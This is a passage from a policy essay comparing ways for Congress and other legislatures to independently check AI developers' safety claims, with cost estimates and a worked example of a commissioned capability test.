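Opponents can point to the overlap with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service, and to several earlier bills that failed to advance. Kevin Kosar, who signed the coalition's letter, told Transformer that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. The new bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. The coalition therefore wants Congress to fund OTA under the existing law and debate the reforms separately.

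The two-week deadline addresses members' complaint that the old office's reports came too late. But research on scientific advice, cited by Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found that making advice more timely and relevant usually makes it somewhat less credible or legitimate. An office can summarise existing evidence in two weeks, but it cannot design and run a serious test of a model. The bill's supporters seem to accept this, since *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes both a fast route for urgent questions and a slower one for full assessments.

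Supporters have asked for very different sums. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) requested $76.3 million for about 270 staff in 2027, or roughly $283,000 per person including computers, data and other costs. The table applies that rate to each figure:

| Figure | Amount | Staff at CBO's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent request before the new bill | $6 million | About 21 |
| Coalition's request to restart OTA | $20 million | About 70 |
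| OTA's last full year, in today's money | $48 million | About 170 |
| Zach Graves's estimate for an equivalent of OTA | Nearly $100 million | About 350 |

Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, also signed the letter asking for $20 million. The two figures are compatible because the $20 million would pay only for the first staff, an office and a start on the work. But members who vote for it should know that supporters may later ask for five times as much.

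The office is most likely to fail as OTA did in 1995, because Congress could again pass laws without its reports. A House or Senate rule could give the office a required role. For example, before the chamber votes on a bill that depends on testing AI models, the rule could require the office to publish a short note on whether anyone can carry out the tests. Takano's 2023 bill had no such rule.

### A larger team at GAO

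GAO already has a technology team, with 157 staff in 2023, and could hire AI testers without waiting for Congress to create an office. GAO's head serves for 15 years, far longer than CBO's director. As an auditor, GAO can also examine federal agencies' records, so it is better placed than any other congressional body to check whether CAISI's tests supported the conclusions the Commerce Secretary drew from them.

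GAO's access to companies is much weaker. When it studied generative AI, it lacked some technical details because developers do not disclose them, and more staff would not solve that problem.

Thirty testers would cost about $17 million a year, assuming twice CBO's average cost per employee to allow for higher salaries. That is about 2 per cent of GAO's 2025 budget of roughly $810 million. The coalition accepts that GAO does useful work but maintains that GAO's culture and mission will always prevent it from replacing OTA. Several signatories have campaigned for a separate office for years, so their view is predictable, but outside reviewers raised the same doubt about GAO's first technology assessment.

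The doubt is stronger for broad studies of a technology's future than for testing. Auditors already compare claims with evidence, keep records that others can check and let the people they audit respond. A GAO team could test well and still produce results too slowly for members, since auditors tend to review a draft many times. The team could also lose funding in a dispute about GAO's other work.

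### A wider mandate for the budget office

Budget offices already have to make assumptions about AI, because faster productivity growth raises tax revenue. CBO's projections include a boost from AI of 0.1 percentage points a year, according to The Center Square. That would make output about 3 per cent higher after 30 years. Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, would assume a larger effect but doubts that anyone can know the true figure. In July 2026 he said he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending.

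When an MP asked the UK Treasury to commission an AI impact assessment from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the minister Emma Reynolds replied that the OBR decides for itself what to publish. In her answer, which UK Parliament recorded in September 2025, she quoted the OBR's view that AI could raise productivity but that the size and timing of the effect were highly uncertain.

A budget office with a few AI specialists could also check ministers' claims about how much money AI will save, and publish how its forecast would change if AI progressed faster. Ten more analysts at CBO's average cost would add about $2.8 million a year. They would inherit the office's established reputation and its required place in the budget process.

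That reputation is also the best argument against going further. Economists have no special skill at judging whether a model's safeguards work, and one badly mistaken safety finding could make members doubt the office's costings too. CBO also has a backlog of bills, and if the same budget had to pay for AI specialists, members would wait even longer for estimates. Its right to data does not cover private companies. A budget office is therefore well suited to checking claims about money that depend on AI, but not claims about dangerous capabilities.

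The POPVOX Foundation's request to Congress includes $250,000 for CBO to try AI tools. The money might speed up CBO's own work, but it would not pay anyone to check claims about AI.

### An executive regulator that reports to lawmakers

The most prominent American bills would build up the executive's evaluators instead of Congress's. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the FRONTIER Act to the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who introduced its part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits.

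By early December, Congress had three such proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan has revised it | Independent evaluation of large developers | No binding federal safety standards |
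| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator has to keep pace with every release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The main attraction is access, because a regulator that can block a release can insist on seeing the model first. Government evaluators inside companies might not be very expensive. The private evaluator METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for its investigation at Anthropic. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 12 or 13 people, or about $7 million at twice CBO's average cost per employee. But each team would cover only one subject, and the government would also need people to run tests.

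Supporters disagree about who should do the testing. In the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported the bill, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an approach that also relies on private assessors, but points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent. It adds that a rule requiring tests before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. In a market with five customers, each would also have a lot of influence over the verifiers it pays.

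Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the original draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A major complaint concerned a clause that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have overridden state rules on developing AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought the clause would make it do more harm than good. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so this objection does not apply to them.

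Legislators would still have a problem, because a regulator in the Commerce Department answers to the Commerce Secretary, who changed CAISI's mission in 2025 without asking Congress. A duty to report to lawmakers helps only if the law specifies what they receive, since an annual summary would let officials choose which results to mention. Congress would learn more if the regulator had to send its full test reports to designated committees on the day the secretary received them, and if its technical head could testify without prior clearance.

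The same concern applies to the Office for Superintelligence that Policy Exchange, a British think tank, has proposed. Its report, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), argues that existing government structures cannot handle the speed and scale of the change. That is a reason to give ministers better technical advice, but the office would not give MPs an independent check on ministers unless MPs could also see its evidence and veto its leaders, as they can veto the OBR's.

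Only an executive body can realistically hold some powers, such as deciding case by case which products a company may sell. A legislature should not make those decisions, but it can investigate a model. Even with a strong regulator in place, legislative staff could still check whether the regulator was testing the right things and reporting the results honestly.

### A small unit that commissions tests

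A legislature could instead hire about 20 people to turn members' questions into testable claims, collect existing evidence, pay outside specialists to fill the gaps and review the results. The unit could belong to GAO or a revived OTA, or stand alone. If it were part of OTA, the ban on running test facilities would matter less, because contractors would do most of the testing.

Supporters could argue that with this approach the legislature doesn't have to compete with developers for a hundred engineers, and can change contractors as the technology changes. Kosar told Transformer that such an office would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but could hire staff who know far more than the average legislator. Such staff can write a good test specification and spot a weak result.

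There are serious objections. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and most need to stay on good terms with developers to keep their access. The unit's own staff could also lose the skill to judge tests if they never ran any, so they should probably repeat a small part of each test themselves, on a contractor's equipment if necessary. A unit this small would be easy to close, and losing three or four people could severely weaken it.

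### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a Senate committee that its new model gives an untrained person no meaningful help in attacking a water company's computers. The committee asks the unit whether the evidence supports the claim.

In the first week, the unit agrees on the wording of the claim with the committee. It establishes that the claim covers the public version with its safeguards on, that "untrained" means someone who has never worked in computer security, and that "help" means a higher chance of breaking in than with an ordinary search engine. The developer can comment on the wording. If the developer will not say what it meant, the unit reports the refusal.

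The unit then asks the developer for its evidence, starting with a list of every test it has run on the subject, including unfinished and unfavourable ones, and a signed statement that the list is complete. The unit needs the list because it cannot request tests it does not know exist, just as Canada's budget officer could not request an F-35 estimate he did not know existed. It also asks CAISI and other evaluators what they have found. After two weeks, the committee receives a short interim answer, which may be only that the developer tested the model on general hacking exercises and never with untrained people.

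Different evidence answers different parts of the question, and a subpoena would help with only some of it:

| Evidence | What it could show | How to get it voluntarily | What a subpoena adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public version | How well the safeguards work for ordinary users | Pay for access | Nothing |
| A version without safeguards | What an attacker could do if the safeguards failed | Agreement with the developer | Perhaps nothing |
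| Internal test records | Whether the developer left out bad results | Ask the developer | A legal duty to produce them |
| Records of misuse since release | Whether the safeguards have failed in practice | Ask the developer, with users' names removed | A legal duty to produce them |

Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024) still includes the OTA board's power to demand witnesses, books, papers and documents, provided some members of both parties agree. The wording suits test records and emails, but it does not mention access to a working model, and a developer could fight a demand for it. Congress would also have to fund the office and fill the board before anyone could use the power. A unit outside OTA would have to ask a committee to issue a subpoena, which usually means persuading the majority party.

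The power to subpoena may be useful even if it is never used, because a developer is more likely to sign a reasonable access agreement if the alternative is a public legal fight. But that fight could last longer than the model stays on the market. A law requiring developers to give the unit the same access as an executive-branch evaluator would work faster.

Next, the unit commissions a test from a contractor that has no shares in the developer and takes no payment from it. The test uses an existing simulated network, since the UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build a new one. The contractor recruits 60 untrained volunteers and randomly assigns 30 to use a search engine and 30 to use both a search engine and the model. Meanwhile, skilled testers try to get round the model's safeguards, because an attacker could copy a method someone else had posted online.

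Suppose three volunteers succeed, all in the group with the model. If the model made no difference and three of the 60 volunteers would have broken in anyway, the chance of all three being in the same group would be about 24 per cent, so the unit could say only that the result was suggestive. If six succeeded, all with the model, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent and the unit could report that the evidence contradicted the claim. If nobody in either group succeeded, the unit would report that it had found no sign that the model helped, and explain that the network may have been too hard for the volunteers whatever tools they had.

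Before the test starts, the unit should decide and publish how many volunteers it needs, so that nobody can accuse it of stopping when the figures suited a party.

The unit would need to protect confidential material from the start. Staff could read the developer's internal records on its premises or in a secure room and take away only their notes. Holding fewer files would limit what an intruder could steal, a risk illustrated by CBO's breach in 2025. The unit would also need a separate network and an exemption from the House's normal software review, or would have to use a contractor's systems. Wilson told the subcommittee that these reviews quite often take more than a year, by which time a model may be obsolete.

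Around the twelfth week, the developer receives the draft and has ten working days to reply. It can correct factual errors, identify passages that would help an attacker, and write a response that the unit prints in full beside its findings, but it cannot delay the report or delete a conclusion. The unit publishes a list of the changes it made at the developer's request, which would make it harder for the developer to pressure the unit privately.

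A developer may still insist that the whole study is wrong and accuse any outside reviewers of bias, as a critic did in OTA's missile-defence dispute. The unit could guard against this by having senior members of both parties agree on a panel of reviewers each year, before anyone knows which reports will be disputed.

The report goes to the committee and the public at the same time. It gives the number of attempts, success rates, model version and date, and test conditions. Detailed attack methods go only to cleared members and reviewers. The 1972 Act lets OTA's board withhold material under the exemptions in freedom of information law, which include trade secrets. The unit should therefore state whether it left each passage out for safety or to protect the developer's business, and whether the omission affects the conclusion. The unit would decide what to redact after hearing the developer's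 case, whereas Anthropic itself decided what METR had to redact.

The whole process would take about four months. The developer might have released another model by then, so the committee could ask the contractor to repeat the main test on it, which would be much quicker.

The unit would not recommend whether to allow the model's release. The senators would decide whether the product was useful enough to justify a small amount of help to attackers.

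### Estimating the cost

No legislature has run such a unit, so any cost estimate rests on assumptions. This one covers 20 staff: 12 technical specialists and eight others, who are lawyers, security officers, editors and managers. It uses CBO's average of $283,000 per person for those eight, and twice that, about $565,000, for the specialists and outside testers.

METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Two and a half people working for that long would do roughly half a year of one person's work, which would cost about $300,000 at the higher rate. The size of the team that built the British test network is not public, but a similar network would cost about $2.4 million if ten people worked on it for five months.

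| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 12 × $565,000 | $6.8 million |
| Other staff | 8 × $283,000 | $2.3 million |
| Outside reviews of developers' evidence | 6 × $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| New test environments | 2 × $2.4 million | $4.7 million |
| Computing, model access and volunteers | Assumption | $1 million |
| Extra security | Assumption | $2 million |
| Total | | About $18.6 million |

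The total would be about $12 million if each person cost CBO's average, and about $23 million if each test environment needed 20 people instead of ten. The security figure may be too low. CBO expects to spend over $7.1 million on cybersecurity, and a unit holding AI companies' secrets might attract more capable intruders. Sharing another agency's secure systems would save money but make the unit somewhat less independent.

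The total is close to the $20 million the coalition wants for restarting OTA. Congress could use that money to run a commissioning unit inside the revived office before deciding whether to pay for anything nearer Graves's figure. But the $20 million could not also pay for studies of fusion energy, biotechnology and everything else supporters want the office to cover.

### How the models compare

| | New technology office | Larger GAO team | Wider budget office mandate | Executive regulator | Commissioning unit |
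|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Effects of technology, and policy options | Audits and technology assessments | AI's effects on the economy and public money | Testing and regulating models | Checking specific claims for members |
| Access | Agencies' information; companies' papers by subpoena | Agencies' records | Agencies' data | Strongest, if Congress passes the law | Agreements, unless it shares OTA's powers |
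| Protection | Board with equal party numbers, but annual funding | Large parent body and a long-serving head | Established reputation and a required role | Ministers can change its priorities | Weak by itself |
| Staffing and yearly cost | About 70 for $20 million at first; perhaps 350 for $100 million | 30 more for $17 million | 10 more for $2.8 million | At least $7 million for staff inside five companies, plus testing | 20, plus contractors, for $12–23 million |
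| Likely failure | Members find they can do without it | Slow reports, or cuts aimed at GAO's other work | It strays into safety questions and damages its reputation | Lawmakers hear only the executive's account | Too few independent testers to hire |

The commissioning unit inside a revived OTA looks like the best place for Congress to start. It would have a legal basis, a board on which neither party has a majority, and possibly a way to get companies' records. It would also require less hiring than a full testing laboratory. If Congress will not fund a separate office, GAO is the safer choice because being part of a larger agency would protect a small team from a symbolic budget cut. CBO could add its few AI specialists in either case.

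None of these would make an executive regulator unnecessary. If Congress passed one of the three regulatory proposals, the unit would have an easier job because it could review the regulator's tests instead of negotiating access to each model. Otherwise, it would depend heavily on developers' goodwill.

### Parliamentary systems and small countries

In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority on committees. A power to demand documents is therefore less useful to the opposition, and a rule that only committees can request work could keep awkward questions from reaching the unit. Australia's rule that any member can ask for a costing is a better model. Each party could have a guaranteed number of AI requests a year, which would protect a small staff from overload.

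Britain already has strong testers in the AI Security Institute, so a unit in Parliament could review the institute's work and would need to commission few tests itself. It would need a legal right to the institute's full reports, including the parts that developers had asked the institute to withhold. Without that right, the unit could do little more than read what the institute had already published. The OBR costs about £127,000 a year for each member of staff. Twelve reviewers at twice that rate would cost about £3 million a year, or roughly half the OBR's budget.

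A small country has fewer options. The median fiscal council in the EU has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000, or about €138,000 per person. Four AI specialists at twice that rate would cost €1.1 million, more than the council's entire budget. A small country also has little leverage over a foreign developer, which could refuse to cooperate without losing many customers.

Ten parliaments could fund a shared €5 million unit by paying €500,000 each. In the EU, the unit could ask the European Commission to share its test results, although national parliaments would first need a right to see them. The parliaments would also have to agree on whose requests came first. American states might face the same choice about whether to share a unit. Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time Transformer counted, and few states could afford their own testing unit.

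Each parliament could employ two or three evaluators of its own for questions that nobody else is likely to ask. For example, a model's safeguards may work less well in Estonian or Maltese than in English, and a ministry's plan to automate benefit claims depends on national rules that a foreign tester would not know. These checks need local knowledge and access to the public version of a model, which even a small parliament can afford.
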